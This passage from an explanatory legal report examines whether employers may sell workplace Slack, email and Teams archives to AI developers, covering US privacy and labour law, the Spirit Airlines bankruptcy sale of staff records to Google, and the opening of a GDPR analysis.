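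Slack also needs a legal basis for giving the employer messages that other people wrote. Under the Stored Communications Act, a remote computing service, roughly an outside storage or processing service, needs only the consent of the subscriber, which is the employer. An electronic communication service, which lets people send and receive messages, needs consent from the writer or a recipient. Slack does both jobs. The distinction decided part of the *Quon* litigation over a police officer's pager. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the wireless company Arch Wireless had broken the Act by giving the city transcripts of the officer's messages, because the city paid for the service but had neither written nor received them. The Supreme Court later reversed the Ninth Circuit on a different question and left this ruling in place.

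Slack's user terms are therefore legally important, because Slack could treat an employee's acceptance of them as the writer's consent. The engineer's consent would also cover the messages the bookkeeper sent in a direct conversation between them, since one recipient's consent is enough.

Courts also disagree about whether the act protects old messages. It covers messages in "electronic storage", which means either brief storage during transmission or storage for backup. The Third Circuit noted a serious argument that an email that has been read is in neither kind of storage, but in 2004 the Ninth Circuit treated a delivered copy on a provider's server as a backup. Most messages in an archive have been read, so these sections might leave much of it unprotected in some parts of the country.

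The vendor's duties do not apply to a copy the employer has downloaded. Section 2702 does not stop the employer from passing that copy to a broker, because the employer does not offer a communication service to the public.

### What employees can expect to keep private

Outside the statutes, an employee can sue for intrusion upon seclusion, a civil wrong that most states recognise. She must usually show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Government employees can also rely on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

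In *Michael A. Smyth v. The Pillsbury Company* (1996), an early ruling on work email, the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled against an employee dismissed over his messages. Smyth, a regional manager, alleged that Pillsbury had repeatedly assured staff that their emails were confidential and that it would not use them as grounds for dismissal. In October 1994, he exchanged emails with his supervisor from home. Pillsbury dismissed him, saying the messages included a threat to "kill the backstabbing bastards" in sales management. The judge ruled that Smyth lost any reasonable expectation of privacy once he sent the comments to a second person over a system the whole company used, and that the company's interest in preventing such comments would have outweighed any privacy interest he still had.

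Later courts have paid more attention to what employers tell their staff. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re Asia Global Crossing, Ltd* (2005) concerned five officers of a collapsed telecommunications company who had used its email to write to their personal lawyer. The trustee who took over the company wanted to read the messages. Judge Stuart Bernstein asked four questions, which other courts have since adopted:

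- Does the company have a policy that bans personal or other objectionable use?
- Does it monitor its employees' computers or email?
- Do third parties have a right of access to the computer or the emails?
- Did the company tell the employee about its policies on use and monitoring, or did the employee know about them anyway?

The trustee produced a policy stating that all messages were the corporation's property and were not private. The officers denied that the policy applied to their company. Because the evidence was in dispute, Bernstein declined to rule that the officers had lost their legal privilege by using the company's system. He found that the company clearly had access to the messages, and compared sending one to placing a copy in the company's files.

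In *City of Ontario, Cal. v. Quon* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a California police department's search of an officer's pager messages was reasonable. The department had given Sergeant Jeff Quon a pager with a monthly message limit. When officers kept exceeding it, the department obtained transcripts from the wireless company to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Many of Quon's messages were personal, and some were sexual. The justices assumed, without deciding, that Quon had an expectation of privacy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Public Employees' Right to Privacy in Their Electronic Communications* (2010) explains. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private employers, but the Court also remarked that such a review would be "reasonable and normal in the private-employer context", according to InfoLawGroup's *Quon* (2010).

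In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for an employee. Marina Stengart, a manager at the home-care company, had used her work laptop to email her lawyer through a personal, password-protected Yahoo account. The laptop automatically saved copies of the pages she viewed, and the company recovered them after she left and sued for discrimination. The court held that she could reasonably expect the emails to stay private. The company's policy did not mention personal web accounts, and it allowed occasional personal use. The court added that even a clear policy could not have entitled the company to read her messages to her lawyer.

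The rulings give an employer wide freedom to read ordinary work messages, especially if it has a written policy and has told its staff about it. Messages from personal accounts and messages to a personal lawyer are better protected. The billing company can therefore read both its engineer's diagnosis of the rounding fault and her account of her father's illness if she wrote them on its Slack.

### From reading a message to selling it

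None of those employers had sold their staff's messages. An employee could argue that the cases do not decide whether an employer may do so, because the courts looked closely at why the employer read the messages. The judge in *Smyth* weighed the employee's privacy against the company's interest in stopping unprofessional conduct. In *Quon*, the department had a work-related reason, examined two months of messages and removed those Quon had sent while off duty. A company that sells ten years of chat to raise money has no comparable reason to disclose any particular message and does not similarly limit what it hands over.

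The employee could also argue that being open to one's employer is different from being open to everybody. In *Asia Global*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York accepted that people who write to colleagues about the company's business can ordinarily assume that the recipients will keep it from outsiders. The court was discussing legal privilege, which protects the company as much as its staff, but it did recognise this difference.

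An employer's best argument for selling staff messages comes from the earlier stage of Carol Walker's litigation. In 2018 the Third Circuit held that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy towards her employer in emails on its system, and that the employer could therefore agree to give them to prosecutors. A company might argue that it can likewise give messages to a buyer, but the comparison is imperfect because the ruling applied the Fourth Amendment's rules on consent to a search, and nobody paid for the emails.

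The wording of a policy could affect what the employer may do with staff messages. Internet Library summarises a case in which a city employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in emails after signing for a policy warning that the city could access and disseminate them. Most employers' policies warn about monitoring, and a court might hesitate to treat that as a warning about sale to an AI developer. Employers can fix this by adding a sentence about sale, and those planning to sell messages have good reason to do so.

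Even an employee with a reasonable expectation of privacy needs a legal claim that covers what the employer did. Intrusion concerns prying, and an employer that exports its own archive may never look at the messages. A claim for public disclosure of private facts normally requires the defendant to reveal the facts to the public at large, and a confidential sale to one developer does not do that. An employee who sued today over the sale of routine work chat would therefore probably lose, though no court has approved such sales in general. The colleague with the bad back would have a somewhat better case, because information about his health was never the company's to sell.

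### California's rights for workers

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over personal information that companies hold about them. It has fully covered employees, job applicants and contractors since January 2023, when a temporary exemption expired. An exemption for business contacts expired at the same time, so if the bookkeeper lives in California, she has the same rights as the billing company's own staff.

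| Right | What the colleague with the bad back could do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn what his employer collects, why, how long it keeps it and whether it sells it | The notice may be somewhere in a long staff policy |
| Access | Ask for the personal information the company holds about him | The company must search years of messages and protect other people's privacy |
| Deletion | Have the company delete information it collected from him | This may not cover what his colleagues wrote about him, and the company can keep what it needs for legal duties and some internal uses |
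| Opt-out of sale | Tell the company not to sell personal information about him | He has to find out in time |

The opt-out is the most useful of these rights in a sale. It covers information about a person regardless of who wrote it, so it should cover the joke about the colleague's sick leave even though the right to deletion may not. The act defines a sale to include a transfer in exchange for something valuable other than money. It also forbids employers from retaliating against workers who use these rights.

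Even if nobody opts out, the company's use and disclosure of personal information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Under California's regulations, this depends on what the person would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the kind of information and how clearly the company explained its plans. The company needs consent for any use that fails this test.

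This rule looks like a serious obstacle to selling old messages. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that employees could not have imagined, when they accepted their jobs, that data collected for their work would train AI models. That is especially plausible for messages from 2015. An employer could reply that it disclosed AI training in a later notice, but a later notice does little to change what someone expected when she wrote the message. No published decision appears to apply the rule to a sale of workplace chat.

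The act does not count a transfer of personal information as a sale if it is part of a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar transaction in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the business. If the buyer wants to use the information in a way that is materially inconsistent with earlier promises, it must first give prominent notice. Since 2025, the buyer has also had to honour opt-outs that people gave to the previous owner.

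A rival that bought the billing company and kept it running would fit this exemption, but an AI developer that bought only a copy of the Slack archive would not obviously take control of any part of the business. A regulator would have good reason to reject any argument the developer might make that the archive is itself part of the business, because that reading would exempt almost every sale of data by a failing company.

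Many sellers may be too small for the act to cover. It generally applies to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The typical startup selling its archive through a wind-down firm has too little revenue to meet the first test. It might meet the last one if the archive is the only thing it sells in its final year.

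A broker that buys uncleaned messages from such a startup may also have legal obligations. California requires data brokers to register if they sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, and since August 2026 they have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. The bookkeeper could use the website without knowing which broker had her messages, but it is less clear how a broker would find every remark about her in millions of lines of chat.

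The act does not cover data that meet the state's legal standard for de-identification, so brokers have a strong incentive to say that their archives meet it. Under the act, workers can sue only over certain data breaches, and they depend on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to enforce their other rights.

### States that exclude workers

Elsewhere, most workers have no equivalent rights. Frerick and colleagues counted 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws by July 2026, and only California's protected workers. Virginia's law, for example, excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context from its definition of a consumer. The engineer and the bookkeeper, both writing for work, would therefore have rights in Virginia over their shopping history but not over a decade of their work messages.

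New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Maine passed a broader law in 2026 that makes employers disclose workplace surveillance before it begins and lets employees refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones. These laws help workers learn that their employer is collecting information but don't give them a say in where it goes afterwards.

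Illinois has a law on biometric information, such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Companies need consent to collect this information, and they can't sell it or otherwise profit from it. Individuals can sue over violations. An ordinary meeting recording is probably not a voiceprint, but software that identifies each speaker by voice may create one. A company with staff in Illinois would be wise to leave voiceprint files out of any data it sells.

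### Organising talk in the archive

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Protection begins when workers start talking to each other, so a chat thread in which two engineers complain about night shifts can be protected. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so it would not cover a manager who supervises staff or a freelance programmer.

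An employer may not spy on this activity in a way that tends to interfere with it, or give workers the impression that it is spying. But it can usually keep using a monitoring system installed before any organising began. For example, it could keep its Slack archive as usual but could not start searching it for the word "union" to find out who was behind a campaign. Frerick and colleagues point out that this rewards employers for installing surveillance early.

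It is hard for a worker to prove that she was dismissed for organising. She must show that the employer knew about her activity and that hostility towards it was part of the motive. The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. Federal law does not require the employer to disclose its monitoring, so she may never learn that anyone read her messages. In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful unless the employer could justify it, but the office withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

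It is untested whether an employer would break the law by selling staff messages about union organising to an AI developer. The union could argue that staff will stop discussing their pay in messages if they expect outsiders to receive them. The employer would answer that the buyer has no power over their jobs. Timing could decide the matter, because announcing a sale during a union campaign would look far more coercive than selling the archive after everyone had left.

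Airline staff organise under a different statute, the Railway Labor Act, and one case under it more closely resembles a sale of messages. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (2002), a pilot ran a password-protected website that criticised his employer and his union's leaders. An airline vice president used other pilots' names to get in. The Ninth Circuit rejected the pilot's interception claim because the airline had viewed stored pages, but it allowed his labour claims to continue, including one that the airline had disclosed the site's contents to a union leader he opposed. Disclosure to an outsider can therefore be part of unlawful interference, though the union leader had a direct stake in the dispute and an AI developer normally would not.

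An archive could also harm organisers if a firm that screens job applicants obtained it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on background reports, would then require a prospective employer to get the applicant's permission and to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. These duties would not normally apply if the same messages were sold for AI training, since nobody would be using them to judge a particular applicant.

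### Would an employer have to bargain over a sale?

If staff have a union, the employer must bargain with it over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The Supreme Court said in 1979 that this duty covers matters "plainly germane" to the working environment that are not at the core of a company's control over its business. In 1997 the labour board applied that test to hidden cameras at a Colgate-Palmolive plant and held that the company had to bargain before installing them. A programme such as Meta's, which recorded people as they worked, looks very similar to those cameras.

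Selling an existing archive is harder to classify. The employer could call it an asset sale, like selling a warehouse, and a decision for management alone. The union could reply that the archive consists of its members' conversations, and that people work differently if their employer may sell what they say. Both arguments are reasonable, but the union's is stronger if the company plans to stay in business and sell each new year's messages too.

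A union may also have a right to bargain over the effects of a decision even when it cannot bargain over the decision itself. In 1981, the Supreme Court applied this rule to the closure of part of a business. By analogy, the union might demand that the company exclude medical conversations, tell members what it was selling or share the proceeds. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reported in October 2026 that experts thought the flight attendants' objection raised new legal questions and gave unions an early chance to influence privacy standards. Most American workers have no union. They are also employed at will, as Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji note, so an employer can usually dismiss someone who objects.

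### The Federal Trade Commission and pending bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company might break the law if it promised people one level of privacy and then quietly rewrote its terms so that it could share their data or train AI on it. The warning fits an employer that told staff their messages were confidential and later amended the handbook so that it could sell those messages.

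Applying the FTC staff's nonbinding guidance to employees would still take some argument, because it was written about consumers. The FTC has acted to protect workers' data. In 2009 it reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain CVS Caremark over careless handling of customer and employee records. But that case concerned data security, and the FTC has not established that an employer needs new consent to sell old messages.

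Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on surveillance and on automated decisions about workers.

| Measure | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 7 | The governor vetoed it in October 2025 | Automated decisions about discipline and dismissal |
| Maine L.D. 61 | Passed in 2026 | Notice of workplace surveillance |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Passed in 2026 | Notice of automated decisions about staff and applicants, among other subjects |
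| Colorado SB 26-189 | Passed in 2026; takes effect in 2027 | Notice, correction and human review for automated decisions |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act and No Robot Bosses Act (federal) | Not passed as of July 2026 | Workplace surveillance and automated decisions |
| Washington state bill on workplace records | A proposal when Wilkins reported on it in 2026 | A ban on selling workplace records, even de-identified ones |

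The Washington proposal addresses the trade in archives most directly, and it would also close the loophole that de-identification leaves open in California. Its effect would depend partly on who could enforce it. Frerick and colleagues urge states to let workers sue for themselves. They contrast California's act with the Illinois biometric law, which they consider very effective because people can sue companies under it. Workers would still need to learn of a sale before they could sue, so the right would be much more useful if the seller also had to notify the people in the messages.

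## The sale of Spirit Airlines' staff messages to Google

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 and agreed that summer to sell a large part of its internal records to Google. The sale needed a bankruptcy judge's approval, so Spirit's former staff could object before Google received their messages.

Spirit entered its second bankruptcy in August 2025, under Chapter 11, which usually lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Jet fuel prices then rose steeply, and the airline failed to secure a last-minute government rescue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spirit Airlines Seeks to Start Orderly Wind-Down to Sell Assets* (2026). Two days after its last flights, it asked the court for permission to wind down. About 17,000 people lost their jobs. Six of them sued within two weeks, alleging that Spirit had not given the 60 days' notice federal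 law requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026).

### From the auction to the first objection

Google signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit on 18 June, and four days later the court approved rules for the bidding. The auction was held online on 14 August. Google opened at $5 million. Mercor countered with $5.2 million for cleaned records, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw records and remove the personal details itself. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer with an offer of $7.5 million for cleaned records. The auction is weak evidence of what the personal details were worth. The Next Web points out that Mercor bid more for the raw records than it had just bid for cleaned ones, but bids were rising anyway, and Mercor's backup offer for cleaned records was higher still.

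Spirit filed the result at 10 p.m. that Friday, according to PPC Land (2026). Objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday, 66 hours later, and the hearing was set for Wednesday. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA (AFA), which represented Spirit's cabin crew, had discovered the planned auction in the bankruptcy papers only that month, according to its parent union, CWA (2026). It filed its objection on Tuesday, Gizmodo reported, a day after the general deadline. Judge Sean Lane nevertheless postponed the hearing to 9 September, according to ch-aviation (2026). The hearing was later moved to 14 October, according to MediaPost's *Google, Spirit Face Congressional Pushback Over Data Sale* (2026), and then to 17 November.

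*‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union told the court it did not want to undo the auction or stop Spirit from making money from its data, and that the union's interest was in confidentiality. The union argued that the deal's privacy protections were "consumer-facing" although most of the sensitive contents concerned employees. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* reports that the union gave disciplinary correspondence and payroll history as examples and wanted all flight attendant data excluded.

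Sara Nelson, the union's president, told Hong that Spirit still owed flight attendants their accrued vacation and sick pay. Workers who are owed wages are among a bankrupt company's creditors, so the flight attendants had some interest in a high price for the archive. But even if Spirit had shared the whole $10 million among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, each would have received only about $590.

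### The contents and the price

Spirit attached a schedule to the August agreement that marked each set of records as included or not included. The main sets it planned to sell, after removing identifying details, were these:

| Records | Volume |
|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts, starting in 2018 |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million |
| Files on OneDrive and SharePoint | About 37.7 million |
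| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Employee records | 175,658, starting in August 1986 |
| Payroll records | 3,426,618 |
| Employee tax forms | 148,018 |
| Time card entries | 1,092,000 |
| Software | 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines |
| Crew pairings (the series of flights a crew works together) | 5,014,676 |
| Booking records | 190,312,864, starting in May 2008 |

The archive also included training records, recruiting files and staff travel requests. Its employee records outnumbered the people who lost their jobs in May by about ten to one. Even if some records are duplicates, most of the people in them must have left Spirit earlier, some decades ago, and had no particular reason to follow its bankruptcy.

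From the start, Spirit kept the files that dealt most directly with customers out of the sale. These included 97.5 million customer profiles, the details of 50.2 million loyalty-scheme members, about 31 million recorded calls, nearly 16 million customer-service chats and 2.5 million requests for disability assistance. But it agreed to exclude its employees' medical records only after the union objected.

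The protection for customers had limits. The sale still included booking and payment records, which Spirit would strip of identifying details. Spirit also kept the right to sell its customer list and each traveller's yearly spending separately to hotel and travel companies.

Google's $10 million works out to about 1.7 cents for each of the 600 million emails and Teams messages. This overstates the price of a message because Google was also buying the airline's software, maintenance history and years of fare data. If those made up half the value, the messages cost about 0.8 cents each. Assigning the whole $10 million to the code instead would give a price of 33 cents a line. No division of the price can be exact, because linked records are worth more together than apart.

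Google also agreed to pay for the removal of identifying details, so its total cost was higher than $10 million. The price did not change in November, when Google accepted an archive without payroll and medical records. That suggests these records were worth little to Google, which supports its claim that it was not seeking personal information. It also suggests that Spirit could have left them out from the start without losing much money.

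### Why bankruptcy law protected passengers but not staff

Section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside its ordinary business after notice and a hearing, but it restricts the sale of some personal data. The restriction applies if the company told people, when offering them a product or service, that it would not pass their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and that policy was still in force when the bankruptcy began. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and approves the sale. The court can approve it only if nobody shows that the sale would break other laws.

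Under section 332, the ombudsman must be independent of the parties and advises the court on matters such as the company's privacy policy, what consumers might gain or lose from the sale, and ways to reduce the harm to them. Congress added these rules in 2005, after the failed online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell customer details that it had promised never to share.

The definition of personally identifiable information in section 101(41A) covers names, home and email addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers and credit card numbers, but only if an individual gave them to the company to obtain a product or service "primarily for personal, family, or household purposes". Birth dates and other identifying facts count when they are linked to one of those items.

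Suppose a Spirit flight attendant gave the airline her Social Security number so that it could pay her, and later bought a ticket for a family holiday. The definition covers the address and card number she entered to buy the ticket, but not her Social Security number or Teams messages, because she provided those as part of her job.

The restriction in section 363(b)(1) depends on a policy that the company disclosed when offering a product or service, so a promise in a staff handbook would not have triggered it. Even if Spirit had told every employee in writing that it would never share their emails, the section would not have required an ombudsman to consider the sale of those emails. The employees might have had a claim for breach of contract, but Spirit had little money left to pay them.

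In August Dylan Friesner, an investment banker working for Spirit, told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). He may have meant the term as the Bankruptcy Code defines it, which is narrower than most readers would assume, so the statement could be true even of an archive containing 148,018 employee tax forms. Or he may have meant the archive as Google would receive it, after cleaning.

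Employees can still object to a bankruptcy sale under other rules. The company needs a sound business reason for the sale, and creditors and other interested parties can be heard. The flight attendants also had a collective bargaining agreement that made some material confidential, and section 1113 of the Bankruptcy Code prevents a bankrupt employer from changing such an agreement on its own. Most of the office staff probably had no such agreement.

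### The August agreement

Under the August agreement, Spirit would first send the records to a de-identification agent, an outside firm that removes or changes identifying details. Google could choose the agent or accept one that Spirit proposed. Google would pay all the agent's costs and could comment on the process, and Spirit would have to consider those comments in good faith. The agent would then certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction.

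The Next Web accepts that this is standard commercial drafting. Google also had its own reasons to want the records cleaned thoroughly, because a leak of flight attendants' tax details would embarrass it and could lead to lawsuits. But it was paying for records detailed enough to be useful, and nobody in the process represented the people who wrote them.

The agent had to meet the standard for de-identified data in the California Consumer Privacy Act, even for records the act did not cover. For health information, it had to meet the standard in federal health privacy rules. This gave people in states without a privacy law some protection. But the agent also had to preserve the links between records, which makes it harder to hide who someone is.

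The union and Google read the agreement's privacy clause differently. The clause excluded anything that could reasonably be associated with "a consumer" and anything that counted as personal data under applicable law. The union argued that employees were not consumers, so the clause did not protect them. Google replied that it would not receive anyone's personal information. California's privacy act supports Google's reading because it counts employees as consumers. Other states' general privacy laws do not, so a flight attendant in Florida, where Spirit had its headquarters, could not be sure that the clause covered her. Adding the word "employee" to the clause would have removed this doubt.

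Google promised to keep the data de-identified and not to intentionally link them to any person or household. It could pass them on to other companies that made the same promise by contract. PPC Land found no limit on how many times the data could be transferred and no duty to disclose who received them. A former employee would therefore have no way to trace her messages from one company to the next.

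Enforcement was the weakest part of the agreement. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC argued that neither the union nor the employees could enforce Google's promise under contract law. Spirit could, but it was closing down and would have little reason to sue on behalf of former staff. The agreement counted as Google's public commitment, so a regulator could perhaps treat breaking it as a deceptive business practice, but the regulator would first have to discover the breach.

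### The ombudsman, EPIC and Congress

The court-appointed consumer privacy ombudsman reported in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. She recommended that Lane approve the sale from a consumer privacy perspective, with the personal information of Spirit's 97 million customers excluded. Her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026). The third parties would include suppliers, airport workers and others who had written to Spirit's 80,000 accounts. The review left these groups out because section 332 concerns consumers, so her recommendation is not evidence that the sale was safe for staff.

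EPIC and Professor Seema Patel, represented by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, supported the union in an amicus brief (arguments offered to the court by someone outside the case). Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji set out EPIC's reasoning in an article. They feared that tax and financial details could lead to identity theft, and that messages could reveal workers' health, religion, family life or union organising. They also objected that the employees had no formal role in making sure the agent did its job properly.

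EPIC's lawyers also warned that approval would encourage employers to collect as much staff data as possible in case they could one day sell it in bankruptcy. This seems overstated for large companies, since an airline would be unlikely to build a surveillance system for $10 million it might earn in bankruptcy. The incentive to keep old messages is more plausible, because storage is cheap and a company that deletes its chats after a year now gives up something it could sell.

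On 8 October 121 members of Congress wrote to the chief executives of Google and Spirit. Representative Steven Horsford and Senator Elizabeth Warren led the group, according to Rep. Steven Horsford's office (2026), in *Spirit Airlines to Sell Employee Data to Train Google AI*. The letter, which Rep. Hoyle's office (2026) published, made six requests:

- Exclude employee information as far as possible, including training records, time cards, payroll data and any emails or Teams messages containing flight attendants' information.
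- Agree a method of de-identification with the affected workers.
- Give extra protection to sensitive details, such as medical requests and discipline, even after de-identification.
- Have an independent reviewer check the employee data, and set enforceable limits on how Google and later recipients use them.
- Review labour records and staff communications before any transfer, and ban the use of the data to profile groups of workers.
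- Exclude everything connected with voluntary safety programmes.

The last request concerned passengers as well as staff. Airlines and regulators learn about many dangers from pilots and crew who voluntarily report fatigue and their own mistakes. If employees suspected that these reports could end up in an archive sold to an AI developer, some might stop making them.

Google said in October that it was not looking to buy personal information, and that an independent third party would remove any that Spirit did not exclude. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, thought this contradicted Google's position in two competition cases, where it was resisting demands to share search data with rivals. In those cases, he said, Google was "effectively stating that it's all but impossible to truly anonymize data". Search queries and airline emails are different enough that Google could be right about both,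 though each position suited its business interests.

### The November settlement

By 12 October, before the settlement, Spirit had already agreed to exclude medical and disability data and drug and alcohol test results, according to a union filing that Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji cite. The parties filed a revised agreement on 9 November, and AFA withdrew its objections that night, according to its statement in Aero Crew News, *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). Other unions also withdrew theirs, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*.

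| Subject | August agreement | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff files | Employee, payroll and tax records included after de-identification | Payroll, medical, drug-test, performance, disciplinary and grievance records excluded, along with identity documents |
| Emails and Teams messages | Included after de-identification | Still included, after de-identification to a higher standard |
| Check on the agent's work | The agent certifies it to Google's reasonable satisfaction | An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, must first review the agent's assessment of the risks |
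| Identifying people | Google promises not to do so intentionally | Google may not knowingly identify people, try to do so or profile employees |

The list of excluded staff files combines the accounts in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) and *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Google must also process the data in a secure environment and keep them confidential. Spirit said it was pleased to have reached a resolution with the unions while maximising value for its creditors.

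Excluding whole sets of files is the most dependable of these changes, because Google cannot misuse or leak a drug-test result that it never receives. The assessor is also a considerable improvement. In August only Google had to be satisfied with the cleaning, but now, before the agent can certify the data, the assessor must examine the risk that employees or passengers could be identified, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. Vasile describes a monitor who will also oversee how Google handles the data. If so, the supervision continues after delivery, which matters because people may find new ways to identify someone years later.

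The settlement gave the messages much less protection. Spirit can remove its medical files by leaving out the system that holds them, but employees also discussed their health in emails and chats. If a Spirit manager had joked on Teams about a colleague's bad back, as the manager at the billing company did, Google would still get the part of the archive containing the joke. The colleague's privacy would depend on whether the agent's software recognised the remark and either removed it or hid whom it was about. Congress had asked for messages containing flight attendants' information to be excluded, but the unions did not obtain that exclusion.

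Google also kept the links between the remaining records, which the revised process is meant to preserve, according to Airways Magazine. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever anyone copies, licenses or breaches such a dataset, "someone always finds an opening to connect all the data points". His worry about further copies is sound, although "always" is too strong and he sells privacy services. The August agreement let Google pass the data on, and no published account of the November terms mentions a ban on doing so.

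No reported term of the settlement gives individual former employees a choice about whether their messages are sold. The unions negotiated for their members, and the ban on profiling also helps employees who had no union. But a software engineer who left in 2019 cannot withdraw her messages, and neither can a supplier who wrote to her. The settlement made the sale safer for these people, but they were not asked to agree to it.

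### Approval and its effect on later sales

Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. The same day, AFA filed a notice saying that its withdrawal would take effect only if the court entered an order that closely matched the revised proposal and kept the protections for the union and the flight attendants. EconoTimes reported the next day that the written order was still outstanding and that nobody had confirmed the transfer. Smalley, also writing on 18 November, cited a court filing in which Lane found that the de-identification procedures complied with applicable data protection laws.

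That finding is narrow, because a procedure can comply with laws that mostly leave out employees and still protect staff poorly. Lane also made it after the unions had stopped opposing the sale, so he did not have to decide whether their objections were right.

The order should nevertheless make the promises easier to enforce. A bankruptcy court can enforce its own orders, even after a case has closed, and can hold a company in contempt for disobeying them. If the final order contains the November terms, the union could return to Lane with evidence that Google had tried to identify flight attendants. That would partly answer EPIC's complaint that nobody on the workers' side could enforce the deal. A former employee might be able to do the same without the union, depending on the order's wording, but she would still need evidence of what happened inside Google.

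The order binds Spirit, Google and the others involved in this sale, but for other companies it is only an example. Another bankruptcy judge does not have to follow it, even in the same district, and could give it little weight because the parties had agreed on the terms. Lane did not decide that employees own their messages, that an employer needs their consent, or that section 363 should protect employees as it protects customers. Another bankrupt company can still argue that the Bankruptcy Code does not require an ombudsman for its staff.

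The terms may still influence later sales. A union that objects to the sale of another archive can now point out that Google accepted an outside assessor and gave up the payroll files without paying less. A judge may then ask the seller why it offers weaker protections. Nelson said AFA would seek similar protections in its contracts with every employer and press for federal and state laws. Contract terms would be useful because they would apply before a company fails, while it can still afford to keep its promises.

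Staff without a union would have to notice the court filing themselves, perhaps over a weekend, and pay a lawyer to object. The law firm Patterson Belknap suggests in *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* that selling such archives to AI developers could speed up the automation of office jobs. Staff might also want to raise this concern, which the Spirit settlement did not address. De-identifying the messages would not prevent such automation, because an agent can learn to do an engineer's work without knowing her name.

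## What European and British data protection law requires

European law is much stricter than American law about what an employer may do with its staff's messages. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal ground to use information about an identifiable person, including information in work emails and chats. An employer that owns the copyright in all its staff's messages may therefore still have no lawful way to sell them.

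Suppose a German pump manufacturer with 300 staff wants to license five years of chat messages to an American AI developer. The archive also holds messages from 150 former staff and from 1,200 people at customers and suppliers who wrote in shared channels. One thread mentions a fitter's treatment for depression. The manufacturer would replace names with codes before delivery, but it could still tell who wrote what, so the messages would remain personal data for the manufacturer.

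### Who is responsible for the archive

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The manufacturer is the controller of its chat archive, and the platform vendor that stores the messages is normally its processor. The manufacturer also becomes the controller for licensing the archive when it decides to license it. The AI developer becomes a controller when it decides to train on its copy.

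The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, divides responsibility similarly in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A firm that follows a developer's documented instructions when collecting data may be only a processor. If the developer reuses a dataset that someone else collected, the developer and the collector are in principle each responsible for their own part. Two organisations that together decide the purpose and means of the processing are joint controllers.

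The manufacturer and the developer would therefore usually be separate controllers. If the developer dictated which channels to export and how to link them, a regulator might treat the two as joint controllers for the export. Lawyers could disagree about how much influence the developer must have to become a joint controller. A data broker that buys the archive to resell it is also a controller, even if it never trains a model.

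### Why an employee's consent seldom counts

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if a person gives it freely and for a specific purpose, and can withdraw it as easily as she gave it. In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' group that preceded the EDPB, concluded that employees can almost never give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on their employer. An engineer may sign a consent form from the personnel department because she plans to ask for a promotion next year, even if nobody has threatened her.

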